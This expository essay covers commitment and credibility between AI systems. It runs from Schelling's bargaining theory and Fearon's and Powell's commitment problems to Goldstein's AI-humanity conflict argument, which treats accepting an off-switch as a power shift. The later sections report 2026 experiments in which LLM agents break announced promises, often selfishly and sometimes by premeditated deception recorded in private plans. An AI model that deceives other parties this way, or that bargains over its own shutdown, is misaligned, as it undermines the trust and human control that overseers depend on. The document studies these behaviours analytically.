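# Commitment and credibility between advanced AI systems

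## What it means for a commitment to be credible

In game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, a commitment is a restriction an agent places now on what it will do later. A commitment is credible when the other side has good reason to expect the agent to carry it out. Economists and strategists developed these ideas from the 1950s on, with wage bargaining, price wars and nuclear deterrence in mind. AI researchers have adopted them because AI systems that trade, negotiate or compete for different owners will make promises and threats to one another, and each system will need some reason to believe them.

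Commitments are hardest to make credible in a multipolar scenario, where several AI systems hold comparable power and none can impose its will on the rest. Anni Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, an essay from the research organisation Center on Long-Term Risk, describes the full version, in which no system has a decisive advantage and no outside law has much force over all of them. She compares it to relations between states, where a standard theory holds that governments drift into conflict mainly because they cannot reliably bind themselves to peace, even when they would all prefer it. In such a commitment problem, a deal that would benefit all sides fails because someone would later gain by breaking it, perhaps once power has shifted or one side has sunk money into the arrangement. States without such commitments also pay for arms races and miss out on a lot of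 trade.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025), a survey of what can go wrong when AI agents interact, defines the terms in much the same way. An actor commits when it binds itself so that backing out would be impossible or would leave it significantly worse off, and the commitment is credible when other actors believe it will follow through. But other actors may not know about a commitment made in secret, and they may believe a good bluffer that hasn't bound itself at all. Since a successful bluff counts as credible under this definition, anyone judging a commitment needs a stricter standard, which is whether there is good reason to believe the actor will follow through.

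### Talk, moves and giving up options

Statements that an agent can make without loss and that nothing enforces are called cheap talk. An agent that means to keep its word and one that does not can send exactly the same message. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980; first published in 1960), the economist Thomas Schelling contrasted talk with moves. A move changes the game by bringing visible losses or risks or by narrowing the mover's later choices, so it provides evidence that speech does not. Even an honest agent may be unable to make itself believed. Schelling gives the example of a prisoner tortured for secrets he does not know, who wants his captors to learn the truth but has no way to make them believe it.

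Cheap talk works when interests coincide. Two people who settle an argument about where to meet for dinner need no contract, because neither gains by going anywhere else. Cheap talk becomes unreliable when someone would profit from saying one thing and doing another.

That is the usual position in bargaining. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. If he says he will go no higher, the seller won't believe him, because the seller knows he would pay more. Suppose he then makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him more than $21,000 in total, so he would walk away. A seller who can see the bet must accept $16,000 or keep the house, so the buyer can get his price by making a bet that can only lose him money.

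Schelling wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". He later recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of the founding book of game theory, and then spent five years observing it in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

The bet is a commitment device, meaning anything that prevents an agent from breaking a commitment or penalizes it for doing so. Schelling's examples vary widely. A driver can go too fast to stop, which removes the option of yielding. A motorist can hand a claim to an insurance company, which has its own reasons to sue. Or an agent can attach a penalty to backing down, as the house buyer does. None of these devices is as secure as it looks. The seller might offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that he will collect nothing if the sale goes through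 at $16,000. And if the other side cannot see or does not understand a device, the agent gives up flexibility without influencing them.

### Two games

Two small games show what commitment can do. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players, Row and Column, each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They might be two AI systems that have agreed to stay out of each other's networks, where defecting would mean breaking in. The first number in each cell is Row's payoff and the second is Column's.

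| Prisoner's Dilemma | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| Row cooperates | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Row defects | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever Column does, Row gets one point more by defecting, and the same holds for Column. So both defect and get 1, although both could have had 2 by cooperating. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player gains by changing only their own. Mutual defection is the only one in this game. Roger Myerson's *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (2009) explains why equilibria are used as predictions. If a forecast were not an equilibrium, the players could not all believe it, because at least one of them would then do something else.

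A binding promise can get both players to cooperate in this game, provided that the right player makes it. If they choose at the same time, both must bind themselves, because if only Row does, Column takes 3 and leaves Row with 0. Schelling observed that if Column chooses first, a promise from Row is enough. Row promises to cooperate if Column does, so Column can get 2 by cooperating or 1 by defecting, and both end up with 2. Breaking the promise would earn Row one extra point, so Row will keep it if breaking it means forfeiting more than one point. A smaller forfeit is useless because Row would still defect, and Column knows it.

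Row gains from its own restraint here, which also explains why textbooks list the right to be sued among a corporation's legal privileges. A firm that no one could sue would find it hard to borrow money or sign a contract.

In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. Two AI systems are in a similar position if they claim the same scarce resource and would ruin it by fighting over it.

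| Chicken | Column yields | Column stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Row yields | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
| Row stands firm | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Here each player's best choice depends on what the other does. In one Nash equilibrium, Row stands firm and Column yields; in another, the roles are reversed. In a third, each player stands firm or yields with equal probability, so each averages 1.5 and they collide one time in four. The payoffs alone don't determine which equilibrium to expect.

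Row can commit by visibly throwing its steering wheel out of the window. Column must then choose between yielding for 1 point and crashing for 0, so it yields and Row gets 3. A penalty for yielding would also commit Row if it took away more than one point, since yielding to a firm opponent is worth only one point more than crashing. Schelling equated this power to commit with having the first move. He also warned that, unlike in a foot race, being first does not guarantee a win, because the result still depends on the second player. If Column misses the signal, or has thrown out its own wheel at the same moment, both get 0.

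One-sided commitment leaves Row with nothing in the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma but wins in Chicken. The promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma raises both players' payoffs from 1 to 2, whereas Row's commitment in Chicken gains it a point that Column loses, compared with both yielding.

### Exposing empty words

A Nash equilibrium can depend on an empty threat. Suppose Column moves first in Chicken, and Row announces that it will stand firm no matter what. If Column believes this and yields, Row gets 3 and Column gets 1. These strategies form a Nash equilibrium because neither player could gain by switching to another. But if Column ignored the announcement and stood firm, Row would get 0 by standing firm and 1 by yielding, so it would yield. Row's threat is empty, but the equilibrium holds because Column yields and Row never has to carry out the threat.

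The economist Reinhard Selten closed this gap in 1965 with the idea of subgame perfection. It requires the players' strategies to form a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, meaning the rest of the game from any later point on, including points the players never expect to reach. In practice one starts at the last choice, asks what the player would want to do then, and works backwards. In the example, Row would yield at the end, so Column stands firm at the start and gets 3. Myerson records that Selten and his co-author John Harsanyi credited Schelling with being the first to point out how much depends on whether a player can commit.

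The same test applies to promises. Suppose Row merely promises to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma if Column, moving first, cooperates. Once Column has cooperated, Row gets 2 by keeping the promise and 3 by breaking it, so Row would break it. Column foresees this, and both defect. In Myerson's example, the promise covers two rounds. One player promises to cooperate in the second round if the other cooperates in the first, and to defect otherwise. With the numbers used here, the offer is attractive, since the other player loses one point by cooperating in the first round and gains two from a cooperative partner in the second. The promise still fails, because once the last round arrives, the promiser has nothing further to gain from keeping it.

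A commitment device changes the result of the test at that final choice. If Row has put down a deposit worth two points and loses it by breaking the promise, breaking the promise brings 1 point (3 minus 2) and keeping it brings 2, so Row would now want to keep the promise when the time comes.

Using subgame perfection to judge credibility assumes that each side knows the other's payoffs and that neither makes mistakes. Schelling thought the first assumption extraordinary in most real conflicts, because one government can hardly know how badly another would mind a war that destroyed them both. The assumption is no safer for AI systems whose goals outsiders cannot simply look up, so an observer may apply subgame perfection correctly but to the wrong payoffs.

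### Promises, threats and conditions

Schelling used the word "threat" more narrowly than ordinary speech, which applies it to any unpleasant announcement. In his sense, a party makes a threat when it says it will respond to the other side's misbehavior with an action it would clearly prefer not to take when the time came. A homeowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them anyway. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and he needs a commitment to make it credible.

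Like a threat, a promise needs a commitment, but of a different kind. Schelling suggested defining a promise as a commitment that the other party controls and can either enforce or waive. The target of a threat must not have this power, because he would waive the threat at once. Some promises cannot be made binding even when both sides want them. A kidnapper who would like to release his victim, and a victim who would gladly swear to keep quiet, may find no way to guarantee that the victim will keep the oath.

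Commitments also differ in whether they depend on the other side. Throwing out the steering wheel is an unconditional commitment because it fixes what Row will do whatever happens. Unconditional commitments secure the advantage of moving first. A conditional commitment fixes how a player will respond to the other side's action or, among software agents that can read each other's programs, to the other side's commitments. A threat is a conditional commitment, and is useful only if the other player has yet to move.

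A single rule can contain both a promise and a threat. Suppose that Column moves first in Chicken and Row has bound itself to copy Column's move. Column gets 2 by yielding and 0 by standing firm, so it yields, and both get 2. Row's rule contains a promise to yield if Column yields, even though Row could then get 3 by standing firm. It also contains a threat to stand firm if Column does, even though Row would then get 0 instead of the 1 it could get by yielding. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same rule contains only a promise. Row would want to defect against a defector anyway, so that half of the rule is a warning.

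Sometimes a threat works only if it comes with a promise. Schelling noted that a government cannot get spies to turn themselves in merely by threatening relentless pursuit; it must also promise immunity to those who come forward. Hammond and colleagues give the modern example of ransomware, which extorts more effectively when the hacker can credibly commit to restoring the victim's data after payment. They call commitment power "dual-use" for this sort of reason. They also hope that AI systems will win trust by committing to erase private information, which people cannot do because they cannot forget at will. It is hard to see how one could give agents the power to make such promises and be sure that no extortionist would use it.

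### Credibility without a binding device

Leskelä defines commitment ability more broadly, as an agent's ability to get others to form a model of its relevant actions and future behaviour that matches its own model of itself or its genuine intentions. The model may be probabilistic, and it may include how the agent would respond to others. She uses a separate term, commitment mechanism, for devices like throwing away the steering wheel in a game of chicken.

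Her definition doesn't require the agent to give up an option. A system that has always meant to cooperate, and can show it, has full commitment ability without putting up a deposit. Schelling's prisoner lacked this ability. But a system that can show it intends to defect has just as much commitment ability. If Column can read Row's motives perfectly in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Row's motive is to take the 3, Column defects, so transparency alone doesn't produce cooperation. Row also needs either a settled disposition to cooperate or a device that makes cooperation its best choice, and Column needs some way to see which it is. Conversely, a lock on an agent's future behaviour that no outsider can inspect binds the agent but doesn't add to its commitment ability.

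Leskelä admits that an agent could satisfy the definition and still violate its spirit. It might describe its intentions truthfully but leave out something it knows about the world, or a process it started earlier that now runs without it. For example, a system could honestly report that it plans no attack while a program it released last month carries one out. But she thinks it would be impossibly strict to demand that an agent hide no relevant fact, because even a tiny difference between two agents' beliefs could matter in ways that neither could have predicted.

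## Finding out which commitment is missing

A commitment device helps only if the deal is failing for lack of a commitment. Two parties who disagree about which of them is stronger may keep fighting no matter how many deposits they put down. Political scientists have studied how to diagnose such failures in the case of war. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that both sides lose something by fighting, so there should be some settlement that both prefer to war. Explaining a war therefore requires identifying what kept them from reaching that settlement.

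In Fearon's example, two parties can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can start a fight instead, which costs each party $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both do better with any split that leaves each more than $30. Fearon considers three obstacles to such a split: private information, a missing commitment, and a prize that the parties cannot divide.

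### What more information would change

Suppose each party is certain it would win a fight. Each expects $80 from fighting, and no split of $100 gives both that much. At least one must be wrong, and they could find a deal by pooling what they know. But both benefit from seeming stronger than they are, so a vow to fight is not credible by itself.

Fearon's example is the 1904 war between Russia and Japan. Russian leaders thought they would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had much better intelligence, put his country's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan could not use that knowledge in the negotiations. The Russians had no reason to believe its claims about the quality of its forces, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning less likely. An AI system whose strength lay in an undisclosed software flaw would have the same difficulty,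 because proving its strength would reveal the flaw and the other side could then repair it.

One way to diagnose a failed deal is to ask whether it would go through if each side knew everything the other knows. If so, the parties need evidence they can trust, which a penalty for breaking promises will not provide. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that in many wars a deal would still have failed. In the 1930s, Britain made repeated concessions while it was deeply unsure of Hitler's aims, and it became less willing to settle as it learned what he wanted. Lack of information also explains long civil wars poorly, since after a few years of fighting each side usually has a fair idea of the other's strength and resolve.

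The two problems can occur together. Britain's early uncertainty was real and shaped the concessions. Clearing up such uncertainty may reveal that neither side can rely on the other's promises.

### Prizes that cannot be divided

Two AI systems might both want sole control of the same machine, just as two princes might want the same throne. Fearon accepts that an indivisible prize like this could cause a war between rational parties, but doubts that it often does, because the parties can usually pay compensation, bring other issues into the deal, take turns or draw lots. Mafia families apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts.

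Powell goes further and argues that such cases are really commitment problems. Suppose the $100 is a single indivisible object. Tossing a coin for it gives each party the same chance as fighting and saves each the $20 cost of fighting, so the toss is worth $50 to each and the fight only $30. But the loser of the toss has nothing, and could still start a fight worth $30 on average. The toss settles the matter only if both have bound themselves beforehand to accept the result. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves two firms the cost of a lawsuit only if the loser can't go to court anyway.

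### When one side is about to grow stronger

A deal can also fail between parties who agree about everything, including each side's chance of winning a fight. Suppose systems A and B are dividing a resource worth 1 in each of two periods. If they fight now, A wins with probability 0.8, and the winner keeps the resource for both periods. If they wait and fight in the second period, A wins with probability 0.1. A fight in either period reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

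Fighting now gives A 1.5 on average (0.8 times 2, minus 0.1) and gives B 0.3. To keep the peace, B can let A have everything in the first period. But in the second period B could get 0.8 by fighting (0.9 minus 0.1), so it will not settle for less. That leaves A at most 0.2 in the second period and 1.2 in total, which is less than 1.5, so A attacks.

| | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 1.5 | 0.3 |
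| Peace with no binding promise (A's best case) | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Binding split | 1.6 | 0.4 |

Under the binding split, A would take the first period and 0.6 of the second, and both would do better than by fighting. The missing commitment is B's promise to accept 0.4 once it is strong. A deposit from A would not help. Once B is strong, A could expect nothing from a fight (0.1 minus 0.1), so B could demand the whole second period and gain up to 0.6 by breaking its promise. B's deposit would therefore have to be more than 0.6, and a system that is still weak may not own that much.

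Powell's general condition for this kind of breakdown is that the sides fight if the increase in what the rising side can secure by fighting is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is what there is to divide minus what each side could secure by fighting now, here 2 − 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. The rising side's increase is from 0.3 to 0.8, or 0.5, so the sides fight. (Powell also discounts later payoffs, which this example ignores.) A smaller shift would leave room for peace. If A's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, B could secure just 0.4 by fighting later, and A could get as much as 1.6 without a fight, more than the 1.5 it could secure by fighting now.

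So B has a reason to hold back its own growth. If it held back that much, it could give A 1.6 and keep 0.4, which is more than the 0.3 it gets if A attacks. Fearon finds something like this in older European diplomacy, where powers that gained territory sometimes let their rivals make compensating gains.

In Fearon's account, a declining side like A attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects B to attack. He adds that A's bargaining power would not decline if A could commit to fighting later rather than accepting worse terms. With these numbers, that commitment would not save the deal, because a strong B would rather fight for 0.8 than concede more than 0.2.

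The model also implies that the rising side keeps the peace, since it gains by waiting. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, object that Germany and Japan went to war as rising powers in the Second World War. Anyone using the model to judge which of two systems is dangerous therefore can't assume that the growing one is safe.

### First strikes and dangerous concessions

Power can also shift because one side holds back. In the $100 example, if whoever attacks by surprise wins three times in four, a surprise attack is worth $55 to either party ($75 minus $20), and no split gives both of them that much. Both would prefer $50 each to an open fight worth $30 each, but neither can trust the other not to attack by surprise. A credible promise is missing from both sides, as in the simultaneous Prisoner's Dilemma. Powell treats this as another case of shifting power, because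 a party that keeps negotiating gives the other the chance to strike first.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars by themselves. European leaders in 1914 had extreme views about the value of attacking first, yet they had lived at peace with the same weapons until then. He thinks such advantages more likely narrow the range of workable deals, which makes other problems harder to solve.

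Sometimes the deal itself causes the shift. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, apparently to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they believed he would use the islands to press them for more, and a destructive war followed. Fearon suggests that the missing element was a promise by Stalin not to exploit the islands, though they may have looked like an indivisible stake.

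Concessions of this kind needn't lead to war if the parties can make them in small steps. Powell describes a later model by Fearon in which each small transfer of territory changes the odds of victory only slightly, and the two sides never fight. Peace can break down when one more transfer makes the odds jump, for example by giving a state control of a mountain pass. Powell found that the jump must be fairly large if fighting destroys a fixed share of the prize. If fighting destroys a fifth, the chance of victory has to jump by at least 25 percentage points before war is certain.

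### Paying first and being repaid later

In what economists call the hold-up problem, one side invests first and depends on the other for its return. Powell mentions it briefly as a reason governments pass over worthwhile investments, because someone other than the investor may decide how to divide the gains.

Suppose A can spend 4 on adapting its software to B's machines. The result will be worth 10 to B and nothing to anyone else, and B promises to pay 7, so each would gain 3. Once A has spent the 4, B can offer 1 instead. A is better off accepting 1 than getting nothing, even though it then loses 3 overall. If A foresees this, it won't adapt the software, and neither will gain anything.

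B's promise is missing again, but this time A weakened its own position by spending money it cannot recover; B did not grow stronger. The work may still go ahead without any binding promise if A expects to negotiate a payment of more than 4 from B. Payment in advance would protect A, but then B would have to rely on A's promise to do the work. Dividing the job into stages, each paid for on completion, reduces what either can lose at once.

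### Rapid gains in capability

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, the philosopher Goldstein argues that commitment problems are especially likely between humanity and AI systems that can plan strategically, have goals in conflict with ours and are roughly as powerful as we are. Humanity is in A's position in the two-period example, because it can expect AI to be much stronger later. Goldstein gives three reasons to expect this: AI performance has improved predictably with more data and computing power, some abilities have appeared suddenly as models grew, and AI systems may come to speed up their own improvement.

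Goldstein considers sudden gains in power among the most dangerous, because small steps no longer work. Two obvious subjects for negotiation would also shift power. Letting AI systems improve themselves would make them stronger, and requiring them to accept an off-switch would make them weaker. He recommends limits on capability growth, which amounts to having B hold itself back.

Goldstein's argument depends on a link between better performance and better odds in a conflict, and that link is weak. He himself points out, when discussing private information, that no one knows how to convert a score on a multiple-choice test into a chance of victory. A jump in test scores may therefore mean only a small shift in power, or none.

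The argument applies only partly between AI systems. It depends on relative strength, so two systems that improve at the same pace create no power shift. Uncertainty about which will pull ahead isn't enough to cause a fight either. Suppose A and B are equally strong now, and each is equally likely to be the one that makes the leap before the second period. Fighting now is worth 0.9 to each (half of 2, minus 0.1), while peace is worth 1 on average. Fighting becomes a danger when both can see which of them is about to fall behind.

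This is a reason to make agreements early, before anyone knows who will benefit from them. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* similarly suggests that AI developers may find it easier to agree on compatible designs than their better-informed successors would. But an early agreement still has to bind whichever system later takes the lead.

Goldstein's other worry about commitment is that AI and humanity would lack shared landmarks for limiting a war. Armies can spare each other's cities or civilians, but an AI system may have neither. Two AI systems might find it easier to agree on matching limits, such as sparing each other's data centres. This is a guess, since Goldstein's paper deals only with conflict between AI and humans.

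### Could AI systems commit better than people?

Leskelä gives several reasons for hope. One system might read another's code and see what it will do, which no one can do with a person or a government. AI systems could also redesign their successors to be easier to inspect, if they expected to gain trade by doing so. Copies, or systems built from shared parts, might understand one another well enough to vouch for each other. If A trusts B because they share many components, and B trusts C because of their history together, A and C can check their agreements through B.

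Her reasons for doubt apply more directly to systems that developers train on large amounts of data instead of designing piece by piece. Such systems may be as hard to read as a human brain. Independently trained systems may also lack anything like the shared evolutionary history that adapted people to dealing with one another. A system that is stronger than another in some area may also be able to hide its intentions there.

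Two systems built in the same way may still not understand each other. The Center on Long-Term Risk notes that random differences at the start of training can leave them with incompatible rules for deciding which deals to accept or which threats to believe. They could then fail to agree even if each could keep its promises. Exact copies avoid this problem, at least until they start to learn separately.

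Leskelä thinks early AI systems may be poor at making commitments, even if they surpass humans in other ways, and that their redesigned successors may be much better at it. If capabilities also grow fastest in that early period, binding promises will be needed before AI systems can make them. Rapid replacement makes this harder, because a promise that depends on how one model thinks may not survive an upgrade. The case that AI systems could commit better than people do is good for closely related systems, but much weaker for opaque systems from rival developers.

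### Three tests for a means of commitment

Once the missing promise is known, the parties need a way to make it. Leskelä proposes three properties to look for in it, and thinks that none of the approaches she examines clearly has all three.

- **Range.** It should be able to express many kinds of promise. Lending an expensive camera to a sibling is fairly safe because the two will keep meeting, but that does nothing for a loan to a stranger. In the two-period example, the means must be able to express a promise that B will take only 0.4 of the second period however strong it becomes.
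- **Independence from one architecture.** It should not work only for systems built in a particular way, or it should at least suit the kinds of system that developers are likely to build. A method that requires short, readable code is of little use to a large trained network. If B replaces itself with a different kind of system between the two periods, the promise has to bind the replacement too.
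- **Cost.** It should be worth its price compared with what else the parties could do with the resources. In the example, avoiding the fight saves A and B 0.2 between them. If binding B and checking that it is bound cost 0.2 or more, no split can leave both better off than fighting.

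## Testing whether an AI system keeps a promise that nothing enforces

A bare promise is the easiest commitment to make. Any system that can write can make one, and it can cover anything that words can express. Under subgame perfection, an agent will keep such a promise only if keeping it is the better choice when the time comes. LLM agents, which are large language models set up to act, negotiate or use tools on someone's behalf, may not follow that prediction. They learned from text written by people, who often keep promises against their own interest, and they also make mistakes. Several experiments published in 2026 measure whether LLM agents keep such promises.

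### Comparing words with actions

The simplest measure is how often an agent's action differs from the one it announced. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used it in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* to compare nine models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, in six well-known single-round games. Each model received a prompt containing the rules and every player's public announcement, including its own, and then chose its actual move. There was no penalty for departing from the announcement.

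On average, the models departed from it in 56.6% of cases. Eight of the nine did so in between 54% and 68% of cases, while Qwen3-30B did so in 29%.

The paper counts every departure from an announced action as a lie, including those that benefit everyone. In one of its examples, three players fish in a lake that collapses if they take more than nine fish between them, leaving everyone with nothing. The model has announced that it will take two fish, and the others have announced four each. If the model keeps its word, the total will be ten and the lake will collapse. If it takes one fish instead, the lake will survive and the model will get that fish, but the paper still counts this as a lie.

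Shi and colleagues therefore sort departures from an announced action by who gains from them, assuming that the other players do as they announced. For each kind of departure, they count how often a model made one when it could.

| Kind of departure | Agent's own payoff | Group's welfare | Taken when available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win-win | rises | does not fall | 72.9% |
| Selfish | rises | falls | 38.4% |
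| Altruistic | does not rise | rises | 27.7% |
| Sabotaging | does not rise | does not rise | 19.3% |

The selfish departures come closest to betrayal, and their rate varies widely between models. In the Public Goods game, each player has five tokens and decides how many to put into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. With three players, a contributor gets back only half of each token it puts in. In three-player games, GPT-5 broke every promise to contribute anything, while Qwen3-30B broke none. Qwen3-30B's record does not necessarily show integrity, because in another game, Weakest Link, it also stuck to its announcement in more than nine-tenths of the cases where a change would have earned it more without hurting the group.

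An agent that ignored its own announcement would depart from it half the time in a game with two actions and five times out of six in a game with six. There are three games of each sort, so its average would be 66.7%. GPT-5-mini's rate is exactly that in groups of every size tested, so the other players could have learned nothing about its move from its announcement. The average of 56.6% is high, but it is below 66.7%, so the announcement still has some influence.

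### What an assigned announcement can show

The experimenters wrote the announcements themselves. This makes the comparison fair, because every model faces the same temptations and none can improve its score by promising only what it would have done anyway. The test shows whether telling a model "you publicly announced this" changes what it does.

The test cannot show whether the model would have made that promise itself, or whether it meant to deceive anyone. The other players existed only as text in the prompt, so nobody relied on the model's word. Shi and colleagues argue that a model that ignores an assigned promise would probably ignore its own too. That may be so, but a model might also give less weight to words it did not choose.

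Each model's prompt also included the instruction "Your goal is to maximize your final payout." A model that kept a promise when breaking it paid more would have been disobeying this instruction. The break rates therefore partly measure obedience, and they might be lower for an agent instructed to keep its word.

To test whether the models noticed when they departed from what they had announced, Shi and colleagues had another model, GPT-5.1, grade the reasoning behind 20,428 departures. In half of all cases the reasoning never mentioned the announcement, and in another 4% it mentioned the announcement but no change of course. These two kinds of case together made up a majority for only four of the nine models, so the published scores support a weaker claim than the paper's conclusion that most of the models broke promises without acknowledging it. The share with no mention of the announcement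 ranged from 19% for Qwen3-235B to 83% for GPT-5-mini.

What a model leaves out of its written reasoning is also weak evidence about what went on inside it, particularly as some providers filter the reasoning they release. In one published example, Qwen3-30B concludes in its reasoning that it should keep its promise to catch no fish, but its recorded catch is five. Either the model's answer contradicted its reasoning or someone recorded the answer wrongly, and neither would be a decision to betray anyone.

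### Promises the models made themselves

*When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) removed several of these limits. Five agents played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, read the public announcements of the agents before it, made its own, and then chose an action. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and rated how much it trusted each of the others. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama-4-Maverick. The study ran 20 trials of each of the 126 combinations of game and group, which gives about 126,000 individual decisions.

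In groups made up of a single model, the agents broke their announcements at these rates:

| Game | What the players face | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama-4-Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | They split the bill, so each gains by ordering the expensive dish | 97% | 27% | 98% |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half of them go | 49% | 37% | 99% |
| Tragedy of the Commons | Each wants a large catch, but the lake may collapse | 74% | 54% | 10% |
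| Volunteer's Dilemma | Someone must forgo a small gain or all lose heavily | 29% | 62% | 66% |
| Public Goods | Each gains by keeping its tokens, but all gain if all contribute | 26% | 20% | 88% |
| Weakest Link | Effort is costly, and the lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15% | 0% | 25% |

How often each model breaks its promises depends on the game. Llama-4-Maverick almost always breaks its word in the Diner's Dilemma but seldom does in the Tragedy of the Commons. Its rates range from 10% to 99% across games, the widest range of any model. The paper's introduction gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for "the same model", but 0% is Claude's lowest rate and 98.6% is Llama's highest.

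Claude's perfect record in Weakest Link is limited evidence that it keeps promises when nothing enforces them. If all five agents promise full effort and deliver it, each earns 5, and an agent that cut its effort by one step would earn 4. An agent that expects the others to keep their word therefore does best by keeping its own, as with the two people choosing where to meet for dinner. A test of promise-keeping needs to give the agent something to gain by breaking its promise.

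Shi and colleagues use the private plans to separate planned deception from a change of mind. They call a break premeditated if the agent planned one action, announced another, and then went against its announcement. Nearly all of the breaks by GPT-5.2 and Llama in the Diner's Dilemma were premeditated, but only 4.5% of GPT-5.2's were in the Volunteer's Dilemma. In most of its breaks there, GPT-5.2 announced what it planned to do, then did something else after reading the other agents' announcements.

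The model wrote these plans on request, and the authors warn that the plans may not reflect what drove the choice. The prompt may also have encouraged deception. It contained separate questions about what the agent would do and what it would say in public, along with an assurance that no one else would see the plan. An agent that had not considered saying one thing and doing another might have got the idea from the prompt.

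### Truthful words and cooperative play

Over ten rounds, some agents became much more truthful. In the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent broke its announcement in the first round, but only 6% did in the second, and between 12% and 28% did in later rounds. The agents mostly stopped promising to order the cheap dish, but their orders hardly changed. They kept ordering the expensive dish and earning 2 each, when they could have earned 3 each by all ordering the cheap one.

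In Public Goods, both GPT-5.2 and Claude broke nearly all their announcements at first and fewer than one in ten by the last round. By then, the GPT agents were truthfully announcing that they would contribute almost nothing. The Claude agents' earnings rose from 5 to about 6.1 each, which means they were contributing roughly two tokens apiece. In a group of five, a contributor gets back only 0.3 of each token, so the Claude agents were mostly keeping promises that lowered their own earnings in that round. This is the best evidence in the two studies that a model will keep such a promise when nothing enforces it. However, the published prompts do not give the number of rounds, so the agents may have kept their promises to protect their earnings in later rounds.

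Repetition alone does not make models truthful, however. GPT-5.2's break rate rose from 10% to 33% in the Volunteer's Dilemma, and its agents broke at least 90% of their announcements in every round of the Diner's Dilemma.

In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke 98.4% of their announcements and still earned an average of 2.99, almost the full reward for cooperation, by announcing that they would order the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one. GPT-5.2 agents broke their announcements nearly as often, but they announced the cheap dish and ordered the expensive one, and earned 2 each.

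A break rate measures only whether words and actions match, so it cannot distinguish a broken promise from an unfulfilled threat. Llama's announcements were still informative, because anyone who had watched a few rounds could have reversed them to predict its order. Yet the Llama agents gave one another an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, although nearly all of them were cooperating. Shi and colleagues contrast their measure with that of CoopEval, a benchmark that records whether agents cooperate but not whether they keep their word. The Llama result is a good reason to record both.

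### When different models meet

A model that does well among its own copies can do badly among other models. In the Diner's Dilemma, a single Llama agent that announced first earned 0.82 per round among four GPT-5.2 agents, who averaged 2.37. Among four Claude agents it earned 0.02, while they averaged 2.62. In both groups it did even worse when it announced last, although it could then read all the other announcements first. Claude and GPT-5.2 did not exploit each other. Both began by promising the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, but within a few rounds both were truthfully announcing the expensive dish. Their trust in each other rose from about 1.3 to 4 while their earnings stayed at 2, so the higher trust scores reflected only more accurate announcements.

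Shi and colleagues say the gaps arise because Llama treats announcements as binding and orders cheaply when the others say they will, while GPT-5.2 and Claude treat announcements as cheap talk.

The losses are clear, but I doubt that this explanation is enough to account for them.

Llama agents also order cheaply in all-Llama groups, where everyone announces the expensive dish, so they may order cheaply regardless of the messages they read. When two Llama agents joined three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents came out well ahead, with 4.38 against 1.53, a reversal that the paper does not explain.

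Comparing an agent's payoff with what it earns among its own copies is a better test for exploitation than comparing it with other agents' payoffs, because a gap between agents can arise without exploitation. One Claude agent among four Llamas earned 7.40 in the El Farol Bar game when it announced first, while the Llamas earned almost nothing. But Llamas also stay at home and earn almost nothing when they play among themselves, so Claude took nothing from them. In the Diner's Dilemma, by contrast, Llama's payoff fell from 2.99 among its own copies to 0.82 or less when it was the only Llama in the group.

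### Steadier play is something else

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) reach a more hopeful-sounding conclusion in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*. They had pairs of small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, play four games for ten rounds, including the Prisoner's Dilemma and a version of Chicken. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each agent sent the other a one-sentence message before every move. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8% of the time without messages and 18.9% of the time with them. Of 96 combinations of model, game and setting, 71 became reliably steadier with messages and five became less steady.

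This does not conflict with the high break rates, because stability here means repeating one's own last action. An agent that promised to cooperate and then defected in all ten rounds would be perfectly stable while breaking every promise, and GPT-5.2 came close to this in the Diner's Dilemma. An agent could also be completely unstable but honest if it switched actions every round and truthfully announced each switch. Lorè and colleagues do not report in their main results how often actions matched messages.

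Messages steadied play and also increased cooperation. Pairs that could talk had a mutual cooperation rate 26 to 30 percentage points higher, depending on the game, and earned more. So non-binding messages can change behaviour, even in games where, according to standard theory, players have little reason to listen.

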